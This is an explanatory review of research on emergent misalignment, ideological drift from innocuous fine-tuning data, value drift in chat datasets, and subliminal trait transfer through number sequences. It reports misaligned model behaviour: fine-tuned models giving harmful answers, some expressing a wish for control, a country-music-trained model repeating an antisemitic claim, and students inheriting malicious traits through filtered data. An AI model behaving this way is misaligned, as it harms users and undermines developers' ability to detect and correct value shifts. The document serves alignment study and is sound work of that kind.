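In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs in which a model learned harmful data without becoming as harmful elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the weight corrections at each stage of training. Some schedules shrank the corrections smoothly, some shrank them smoothly and then jumped back to large ones, and others raised and lowered them in cycles. A large correction late in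 training might have moved the model from one solution to another.

They then compared pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and better alignment. A wide gap in alignment would suggest that the better-aligned run had found a different solution. With 200 or more questions, the widest gap was about 4 points out of 100. On a set of 24 questions from the original research, it reached 16 to 17 points. The researchers attribute this to the small number of questions, and the gaps also widened when they cut down their larger sets. In general, the better a run had learned the risky advice, the more harmful it was on everything else.

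The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it can't show whether the runs all reached the same solution or several different harmful ones. Either way, a developer who varied the schedule would not have found a run that learned the advice equally well and was clearly less harmful.

A shift can therefore be invariant and plainly bad, which is a serious problem for the claim that invariance is a sign of improvement. Every run uses the same data and starts from a model for which becoming generally harmful is the easiest way to fit that data, and how easily a disposition fits the data has no bearing on whether it is good.

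Nadaf describes one account that makes the invariance less surprising. Competent but harmful answers carry information about who wrote them, and training on them may revise the model's estimate of the kind of author it is imitating. The data, which every run shares, would then explain the harmful shift, though learning that an author is malicious is not a reason to become malicious.

Passing the test is evidence of improvement only if good shifts are more stable than bad ones, and nothing about how training works guarantees this. If bad shifts were more stable, passing would be misleading. Suppose that 90% of improvements and 95% of harmful shifts survived a change of seed. A developer who started with even odds that a shift was an improvement should then be slightly less confident after a pass, at 49%.

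### The same advice written as code

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) kept the content of harmful training data and changed its format. In one example from a dataset of bad medical advice, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements affect eligibility to give blood, and is wrongly told to avoid both for at least six months. The researchers turned this into a programming task, with data fields for whether the person has started exercising and whether they take supplements.

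Another dataset consists of unpopular tastes, which are harmless but can also cause emergent misalignment. The researchers rewrote these as code, so a sentence expressing fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became a short function that returns that sentence. They also rewrote insecure code as advice about code.

Changing the format reduced misalignment in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. At that average, a shift of 20 percentage points would fall to 9.5.

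Format looks like an arbitrary factor, because whether a false medical rule appears in a sentence or in a line of Python doesn't affect whether it is good to mislead patients. The harmful shift would therefore fail the retraining test at a margin of 10 points, although it would pass if the developer required only that every shift go in the same direction.

However, the format may carry information about the author. A false rule in a program could be a bug, but the same rule is harder to excuse when it is given as advice to someone who wants to donate blood. If the apparent intent behind the answers causes emergent misalignment, as Betley and colleagues suspect, this difference could explain some of the drop.

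The harm may also have moved to contexts that the questions didn't cover. Li and colleagues scored their models on ordinary conversational questions, which resemble advice more than code. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when a question required a reply formatted as Python code. Even models that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions showed some in this format. A model that learned bad medical advice written as code could therefore be more harmful inside a programming tool than its score suggests. The retraining test has to keep its questions fixed, so it can distinguish a smaller shift from one that shows up elsewhere only if those questions include both formats.

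Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) provide separate evidence that the form of the data matters. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing), and fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to questions with the same task than to questions with the same subject. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in the others, but was less harmful when writing critiques. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data, including response length.

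### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues offer a more general explanation of where the harm appears. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and prompts that the model processes in similar ways have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows $u$ and $v$ agree:

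$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, the researchers ran the training prompts through each model and averaged the activations to find the center of the training data. They also ran 822 prompts from real users, chosen because a model could answer them harmfully, and calculated each prompt's distance from the center as 1 minus the cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned the models and had a judge model score how harmful each answer was.

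Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals −1 when they are exactly reversed, averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average was −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training.

The correlation describes a broad trend better than it predicts any single answer. Before calculating it, the researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the result from the best layer of each model, although the pattern held across many layers. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the advice datasets, which may explain part of the trend for those datasets but doesn't seem to explain the trend for insecure code.

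The finding means that a model's value score depends partly on how closely the test questions resemble its training data. It also suggests that developers could check whether a value appears in answers to questions unlike the training examples. A model that had come to care about fish for good reasons should show that concern wherever fish are at stake. If the concern weakened as the questions became less like the training examples, it would look more like a habit picked up from them. Such a drop would be only weak evidence, because people also apply new convictions unevenly.

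### Whether one persona lies behind the effect

Researchers disagree about whether harmful datasets tend to push a model toward the same internal state or each push it in a different direction. The resulting shift should survive most changes of subject and format if the state is shared, but only changes between similar datasets if the directions differ.

Many of those who favor a common cause think of it as a persona. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a different character, because a character who gives bad advice makes the training answers easier to predict. The model then picks up the character's other habits too.

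They support this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The change in this feature also separated every misaligned model they examined, including those fine-tuned on insecure code, from every aligned one.

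Nadaf looked for a persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. He gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. The directions for four subjects, including code, overlapped about 650 times as much as expected by chance. When he removed these directions from the model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. Removing the directions may therefore have left it unable to represent a bad adviser at all, which would prevent misalignment whether or not a general persona exists.

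In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They then compared the attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, across the three versions. Three of the five most influential heads were the same in every version. Restoring the top five heads to their original behavior cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one.

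All three of those datasets are advice, and Li and colleagues think that this is why the models look alike. They compared "misalignment directions", which researchers find by taking a model's average activations when it gives harmful answers and subtracting its average activations when it gives harmless ones. Earlier work had reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between models with different training data. Li and colleagues also found high values when both datasets were advice or conversation, but much lower ones when one of the datasets was code:

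| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

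The medical advice had less in common with its own translation into code than with a list of odd tastes in conversational form.

They also removed these directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%, which is hard to explain if both directions represent the same persona.

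The researchers' other argument against a persona is that models behave differently when told to play one. Harm faded consistently with distance from the insecure code dataset in models fine-tuned on it, but not in models that were simply told to be evil.

Behavior also varies between datasets. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues scored their fine-tuned models on eight kinds of harmful behavior, such as deception and discrimination. Among pairs of models with identical overall misalignment rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight. They write that the cause of emergent misalignment "remains contested".

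The two sides' findings may be compatible. Suppose that two misalignment directions, each of length 1, share a component of length 0.3 and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine similarity is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, which looks like no relationship, even though the shared component could be a toxic persona that affects both models. This could reconcile Wang and colleagues' feature with most of the low values in the table. It doesn't explain why removing the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse. A comparison with removing a random direction would make that result easier to interpret, since removing any unrelated direction might disturb the model.

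On current evidence, harmful datasets probably have some effects in common inside the model, but much of the change depends on the particular data. Both accounts are consistent with a harmful shift recurring under every seed. Their predictions differ more when the format changes, and the effect turned out to be fragile under such changes.

### Invariant to which factor

A developer who varied only the learning schedule would find that emergent misalignment largely persisted, while one who kept the same harmful content but varied its format could see the effect fall by half. The first could correctly report that the shift was invariant, and the second that it wasn't. A verdict on invariance therefore has to name the factor and the margin, as in "invariant to the subject of the advice within 5 points, but not to its format".

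The harmful shift fails when the format varies, but this test would help developers only if good shifts survived the same change. If a model's new concern for animals also shrank by half when its training examples became code, failing the test would not indicate whether the concern was an improvement.

Most experiments on emergent misalignment study harmful shifts, but some also reverse them. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models again on good answers from each of the 12 combinations of subject and task. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to repair a model that had learned to write insecure code, and afterward 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of training steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned.

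The harmful shift depended on the task much more than the repair did, which is the kind of asymmetry the test needs. But the repaired models were returning to values they already had, which may be easier than acquiring new ones. A misalignment rate also can't fall below zero, so repairs of different strength can look the same. And *An Emergent Mirage* attributed the rapid repairs it reported largely to a difference in response length. Before relying on format as a test, the fish-farm developer would need to know whether a model can learn as much concern for animals from code as from conversations.

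## Fine-tuning data on other subjects that shifts political views

The data that causes emergent misalignment usually contains something wrong, such as security flaws or false medical advice. But data that nobody would object to can also change a model's values on subjects the data never mentions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) calls this ideological generalization. A developer might notice thousands of insecure programs in a training file, but would have little reason to worry about questions on tax policy.

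### Economics answers and country music

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. They had a Claude model answer each question from the perspective of a right-leaning school of economics, from that of a left-leaning school, and in a balanced way. On the tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxing capital discourages investment, while the left-leaning answer stresses that the richest people own most of the capital. The answers are in dry academic prose, and the instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. Every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers.

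They did the same with 100 questions about music. The speaker prefers country in one set of answers and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. Neither set mentions a politician or a policy.

The fine-tuned models then answered questions on ten other topics, including criminal justice, health and the environment. A judge model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Each model answered every question several times. If $V_{\text{before}}(p)$ and $V_{\text{after}}(p)$ are the average scores of the original and the fine-tuned model on question $p$, the shift is

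$$\Delta(p) = V_{\text{after}}(p) - V_{\text{before}}(p).$$

The shift for each topic is the average over all questions on that topic. This is the value shift $D(f)$ computed separately for each topic, and a negative number means a move to the right.

Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics data moved answers to the right on all ten topics, by 0.20 on average and by 0.32 on criminal justice. Fine-tuning on the music answers had effects of similar size. Answers to everyday questions about work and shopping also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

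A separate test measured extremism with 85 prompts that invite right-wing extremism, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 that invite left-wing extremism, such as revolutionary violence. The judge scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Average shift on ten topics | Right-wing extremity | Left-wing extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | 0.09 | 0.11 |
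| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country music | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The country-music model's score of 0.65 is remarkable for a model fine-tuned on only 100 short remarks about songs. When a user asked what it thought about Jewish people, the model repeated an antisemitic claim about their power in Congress.

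Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics nearly tripled the score for *left-wing* extremism, so part of the rise in extremity scores probably comes from the model pushing back less on provocative prompts rather than from a change in political lean. Fine-tuning on balanced economics also matched fine-tuning on right-leaning economics on the right-wing test, although in a rerun the balanced version scored 0.29 and the right-leaning version 0.40.

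The evidence for the shift in political lean is stronger, because the shift also appears in tests that don't need a judge. On 1,506 questions from Pew surveys, the original GPT-4.1 answered more like Democrats than like Republicans. After training on country music, it answered more like Republicans.

### Changing the tone and the mixture

Tone is a good candidate for an arbitrary factor because it doesn't affect whether a claim about capital taxes, for example, is true. Graham and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite the economics answers in a chatbot's conversational style, keeping every argument and its political lean. The average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 for the right-leaning answers and from 0.20 to 0.16 for the left-leaning ones. The rightward shift changed by 0.07, so it would pass the retraining test with a margin of 0.10 but fail with a margin of 0.05.

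The conversational tone produced a larger rightward shift on another value score, which came from a test where the model had to pick one of two answers. Conversational prose cut the share of left-leaning choices by 37 percentage points, compared with 27 for academic prose. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be chance variation between runs. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not the choice of random seed.

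Tone had a much larger effect in a pair of datasets about food safety. Both gave accurate answers, but one was written like a scientist and the other like a wellness magazine. On a scale from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous), training on the scientist's answers lowered the model's score on health questions by 0.05, while training on the wellness answers raised it by 0.48. The wellness-trained model also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions. The two models had learned nearly the same facts about refrigerators, but people who write like a wellness magazine tend to share other beliefs, which the model may have picked up along with the tone.

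The balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten topics, although they should have been the neutral case. On the Political Compass, a public questionnaire, they moved its economic score from −8.38 to −3.50, slightly further right than the right-leaning answers did. This is probably because GPT-4.1 started out left of center. Its average lean on the ten topics went from about 0.58 to 0.53, which is closer to the middle but still on the left. Developers therefore can't assume that balanced data will leave a model's values unchanged.

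In another experiment, the researchers mixed each economics set with an equal number of generic questions about programming and everyday tasks. The rightward shift almost disappeared, falling from 0.20 to 0.02, while the leftward shift fell only to 0.10. Graham and colleagues suggest that the rightward shift faded more because the right-leaning data worked against GPT-4.1's existing lean. The original GPT-4.1 had also written the generic answers, so training on them reinforced its old behavior. A shift that survives this kind of mixing may simply agree with values the model already had, though a developer who varied incidental content this way might take its survival as a sign that it is more likely to be an improvement.

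Showing a model the arguments and seeing whether it agrees would help separate drift from reasoned change, and the study includes a similar test. Graham and colleagues used few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic. With right-leaning examples, it moved almost as far on new economics questions as the fine-tuned model did (0.21 against 0.26). On the ten other topics its average shift was about 0.01, and on criminal justice it moved slightly to the left.

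If arguments about capital taxes gave GPT-4.1 a reason to change its views on prisons, reading some of them should have had a visible effect. The comparison isn't decisive, because five examples contain fewer arguments than 200. Left-leaning examples did shift the model's views on the other topics by about 0.15 on average, but the prompt had told it to extend the perspective, so this doesn't show that the arguments persuaded it.

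The researchers repeated the training on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. The shifts were smaller than GPT-4.1's but mostly in the same directions, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics. Balanced economics moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did. The country music data moved Gemma rightward on education but leftward on criminal justice, where GPT-4.1 had moved 0.30 to the right. The general effect therefore appears in both models, but which views change depends on the starting model.

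### Two ordinary chat datasets

*Value Drifts* uses two datasets that developers do fine-tune models on, whereas few would use opinions about country music. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that a language model wrote.

The study asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. A judge model estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The first measure, drift magnitude, is the change in the average probability of a stance $s$ on a topic $T$ between two points in training, $t$ and $t'$:

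$$M_s(t, t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

The second, drift time, is the fraction of training steps before the probability enters the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point. "Drift" here covers any change, so a large drift magnitude does not mean that the change lacked good reasons.

Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was already near its peak after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning the same starting model on Alpaca changed the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

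These stances resemble those in the data. Among the examples related to the study's topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. They trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model that wrote the answers. Much of the new model's neutrality on immigration therefore seems to come from an earlier chatbot's refusals to discuss it, which are not evidence that the arguments on each side are equally good.

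Developers often follow this stage with preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. *Value Drifts* reports that preference training changed values very little with standard datasets. Most of its results fit that description, but on one dataset support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 under one training method and by 0.01 under another. The researchers attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mostly in style.

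Preference training on pairs of answers with opposite stances could change a model's values substantially. DPO, a common method, raised the Llama model's support for abortion by 0.84. When the preferred and rejected answers were swapped, it raised opposition by 0.90. Another method, PPO, barely moved the model in either direction on the same pairs, because it penalizes departures from the earlier model. A shift that also appears under PPO has overcome that penalty, but the penalty preserves the earlier model's values whether they are good or bad.

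### What a taste in music reveals about a speaker

Someone's preference for Johnny Cash over Kendrick Lamar is evidence about who they are, though it has no bearing on how long prison sentences should be. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two language models guess whether users of a debate site and of Reddit were Republicans or Democrats. They scored the guesses by F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would get about 0.5. On the debate site, GPT-4o scored 0.74 from posts about religion, almost as high as the 0.75 from posts about politics. Music and sports were weaker signals, but names such as Taylor Swift still served as clues.

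Weak signals of a person's politics are more informative when combined. GPT-4o scored 0.61 when guessing from a single body of nonpolitical Reddit comments, and 0.80 when Lee and colleagues combined its most confident guesses about each user. Similarly, a hundred answers from one consistent country fan would reveal much more than a single answer.

Fine-tuning on the music answers may therefore work much as the persona account of emergent misalignment suggests, by making a conservative speaker more likely, so that the model also produces that speaker's other opinions. In a workshop summary of their study, Graham and colleagues say that they don't know the mechanism, but that their models seem to adopt specific personas rather than become purely right-wing. One model, trained on the opinions of a classical-music snob, moved rightward on personal relationships and leftward on the environment.

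An experiment with sports teams doesn't fit this account as well. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model to name favorite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but in much the same way, showing more support for gun rights and for abortion.

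Some language models connect sports teams with politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT refused requests from self-declared fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who have one of football's most conservative fan bases, in a pattern similar to its refusals of self-declared conservatives. Qwen may make the connection less strongly, or a list of teams may give too little information about a speaker. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoided, or may have become less coherent.

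This result is awkward for the retraining test because the shift looks invariant, but nothing suggests that it was an improvement. The choice of team is clearly arbitrary, and roughly the same shift appeared when Terry changed the team. Both datasets consisted of short, opinionated answers to a single question, and that shared format could have caused the shift whichever teams the answers named.

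### Why the inference is not a moral reason

A statistical inference about a speaker helps predict what that person would say, while a moral reason bears on whether it is right. For example, "people who talk like this usually want longer prison sentences" is an inference about speakers, but "longer sentences prevent assaults" would, if true, be a reason for longer sentences. A novelist may sensibly give conservative opinions to a character who drives a truck and loves country music, but it would be strange if she changed her own vote as a result.

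Let $C$ be the fact that a speaker prefers country music, $R$ the claim that the speaker wants longer sentences, and $J$ the claim that longer sentences are just. The correlation between music and politics gives

$$P(R \mid C) > P(R).$$

Changing one's own view would require

$$P(J \mid C) > P(J),$$

which does not follow. It would follow if country fans were known to be better than other people at judging what is just, but a correlation between their music and their politics is no evidence of that.

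GPT-4.1's political views moved in opposite directions after training on the hip-hop and country music datasets. Inferring that a speaker holds left-wing opinions from hip-hop is about as sound as inferring right-wing ones from country. If an inference about the speaker were enough to justify a change of values, both changes would be justified, even where they contradict each other.

The correlation between country music and right-wing politics may also be partly an accident. *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022) discusses the stereotype that liberals drink lattes. It cites research by DellaPosta and colleagues, who found that such links can be "arbitrary alignments" that form when people with similar backgrounds spend time together and influence one another's tastes, often without noticing. Lee and colleagues mention chance differences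 early in this process as another possible cause. If those differences had gone the other way, country music might now be a sign of left-wing politics, and the same training answers might have moved GPT-4.1 to the left.

The shift goes too far even as a prediction about the speaker. A taste for country music should suggest the opinions of a typical country fan, who presumably doesn't endorse antisemitic claims. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, while the country-music model agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. Some other changes don't look like inferences about a speaker. Models that had learned right-leaning economics became more likely to choose right over left, or clockwise over counterclockwise, in questions about physical directions. Graham and colleagues suspect that a shallow association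 between words explains this.

### What a defender of the shift could say

The shift is easiest to defend for economics. Someone who becomes convinced that people respond strongly to prices has a reason to reconsider questions beyond taxes, such as whether banning a pollutant works better than charging for its emission. Part of the shift on the environment could therefore come from the model's views becoming more consistent. This explanation is less plausible for views on personal relationships, which also moved to the right, and the small effect of the right-leaning prompts is further evidence against it.

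A defender could also argue that musical taste has moral content. *Millions of Co-purchases and Reviews Reveal the Spread of Polarization* (2022) contrasts the social-network explanation with one from social psychology, in which lifestyles have implicit moral attributes that appeal to different ideological groups. The country-music answers give this some support. One recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which is a judgment about decency as well as music. That judgment might justify a model's shift to more conservative views on what children should read at school, but not on race or the German party system. The defender would have to give an argument connecting musical taste to each topic and check whether models without the shift accept it.

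Finally, the defender could point out that GPT-4.1's original politics came from training too. If its left-wing lean was an accident of which texts it was trained on, then moving away from that lean is no loss, and the balanced economics answers might even have corrected a bias. That seems right, since the original values have no special authority just because they came first. But the middle of a judge model's political scale has none either, so a move toward it still needs another argument in its favor.

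The fish-farm developer has a similar problem if her training file mixes the examples about animals with a thousand cooking conversations, most of them with vegetarians. The model might come to care about fish because the examples gave good reasons, or because it was imitating a vegetarian. She could replace the vegetarians with barbecue enthusiasts and retrain. If the model still cared about fish, imitation of a vegetarian would be a much less likely explanation, although Terry's result suggests she should also vary the format of the conversations.

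## Number sequences that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, one language model passes a trait to another through data that does not mention the trait. For example, a model can pick up a preference for owls from lists of three-digit numbers if the model that wrote them had that preference. Unlike a hundred remarks about country music, which contain clues to the speaker's politics, the numbers contain no clues that a reader could find.

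### From teacher to student

Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, used a procedure that most later studies have kept:

1. One copy of a language model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, give an example in which the list begins 192, 437, 362 and the teacher's continuation begins 654, 823, 571.
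3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the lists that remain. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

Students named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Cloud and colleagues also tried teachers that gave malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students of these teachers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

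In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that the filter may have missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers can't distinguish one trait's numbers from another's better than chance.

### Why a shared start pulls the student along

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when the teacher got its preference from a small change to its weights and the student starts from the weights the teacher had before that change.

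Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the matrix of how strongly each number output responds to a small change in each weight. Because both models started from the same weights, their number outputs now differ by about $J\Delta_T$. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

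$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher's numbers never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. Copying them moves the student at least partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's preference has some effect on the numbers. The same argument works for almost any other output the student might imitate.

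A made-up model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this affects a preference for owls. Suppose the model's preference for owls is $3a + b$ and its number output is $a + 2b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ by 0.3 and $b$ by 0.1, which raises its preference by 1.0 and its number output by 0.5. The student is then trained only to close the gap of 0.5 in number output. With a step size of 0.1, one step raises the student's $a$ by 0.05 and $b$ by 0.10, which raises its preference for owls by 0.25.

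In a student that started from different weights, $a$ and $b$ might have different effects. If its liking for owls were $b - 3a$, the same correction would lower that liking by 0.05.

The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it a local result that doesn't guarantee later steps will keep pointing the same way. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Their student copied only extra outputs that don't stand for any digit. The overlap stayed weakly positive throughout training and helped the student learn digits.

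The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for some transfer, at least at first, but not that it is necessary.

### Small models that differ in one respect

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it is necessary. They mainly used Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights. Some versions of the model have the same weight initialization but were pretrained on data in a different order. Others differ in both initialization and data order.

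Researchers had also released versions that were supposed to differ only in initialization. Tang and colleagues found that these versions had the original model's starting weights from the first training step onward, so they pretrained their own replacements.

The Pythia models continue text but can't follow instructions. Tang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences of the form "My favorite animal is the dog", then had it continue lists of random numbers. Each student trained on 10,000 of the continuations that passed the filter. The researchers measured the student's preference as the probability that its next word would be "dog" after phrases such as "The animal I admire most is the".

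Training on any list of numbers can change a small model's behavior, so the experiment also included control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. A student's gain is the probability it gives to the teacher's preferred animal minus the probability given by the control with the same training settings.

Many combinations of settings produced little or no gain, and an average can hide an effect that appears in a minority of runs. Tang and colleagues therefore counted exceedances. For each pairing of a teacher's base model with a student's base model, let $C$ be the highest probability of the target animal in any control student. A student with probability $p$ is an exceedance if

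$$p > C.$$

If the control students for one pairing gave "dog" probabilities between 0.2% and 2%, a student would count only if its probability was above 2%. To estimate how many students would pass this threshold by chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the "control" label 20,000 times among runs with the same settings.

| What teacher and student share | Runs | Exceedances | Chance level (95th percentile) | Median gain among exceedances | Largest gain |
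|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 6,000 | 97% | 258 runs (4%) | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Initialization but not data order | 12,120 | 47% | 383 runs (3%) | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Data order but not initialization | 6,000 | 16% | 264 runs (4%) | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Neither | 26,879 | 19% | 586 runs (2%) | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |

The effect is far above the chance level in every row, but it shrinks greatly. The medians also overstate the effect in the lower rows because they leave out every student that failed to beat all of its controls, which is more than 80% of the students in the last two rows. But the untrained models gave these animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of 0.8 points could double a model's preference.

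When the initialization differs, sharing the data order makes no clear difference. Exceedances in the table are slightly rarer with the same data order (16% against 19%), but that is probably an accident of combining four animals. For dogs alone, the shares were 28% with the same data order and 14% without it, and the average gains in the two conditions did not differ significantly.

Averages over all runs support the rest of the ranking. For dogs, students with the teacher's base model gained about 38 points more than students that shared only its initialization, and about 45 points more than students with a different initialization.

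Tang and colleagues pretrained Pythia-160M again with the original initialization and data order, but on 8 graphics processors instead of the original 32. Splitting the arithmetic differently changes the rounding, and tiny discrepancies can grow over 143,000 training steps. Although the number of processors seems to have no bearing on the merits of dogs, transfer between the original and this near-copy was only about as strong as between models with different data orders.

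The gain also depends on when the student's training stops. When teacher and student had the same base model, the average gain peaked before the end of training. Most of the models kept much of that gain, but one kept only 11% of it.

The importance of initialization may be specific to Pythia. In OLMo, another family of open models, 86% of students with the teacher's base model were exceedances. When the pretraining text differed, the share was 37% whether or not the two models had the same initialization. Both families show a large drop when the student's base model differs from the teacher's, but the order of the remaining factors differs between them.

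### Whether a shared start is required

According to several studies, teacher and student must have the same starting model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a requirement, citing Cloud and colleagues. These studies rely on failed transfers, including one from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model mentioned in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026).

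Hadley and Gultepe (2026) offer a reason for the requirement in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They think the link between owls and particular numbers comes from meaningless structure in a model's weights, not from anything the model learned about owls. A student with different starting weights would therefore have different links and couldn't decode the numbers.

One experiment tested whether meaningful associations carry the preference by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If they did, the noise should have disrupted them and weakened the transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model.

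This is good evidence that shared noise helps, but it can't show that transfer requires shared noise, because teacher and student were identical in every run. In the failed transfers, a gain of one or two points would have been easy to miss because there were only a few runs. Tang and colleagues needed thousands of runs to measure gains of that size reliably.

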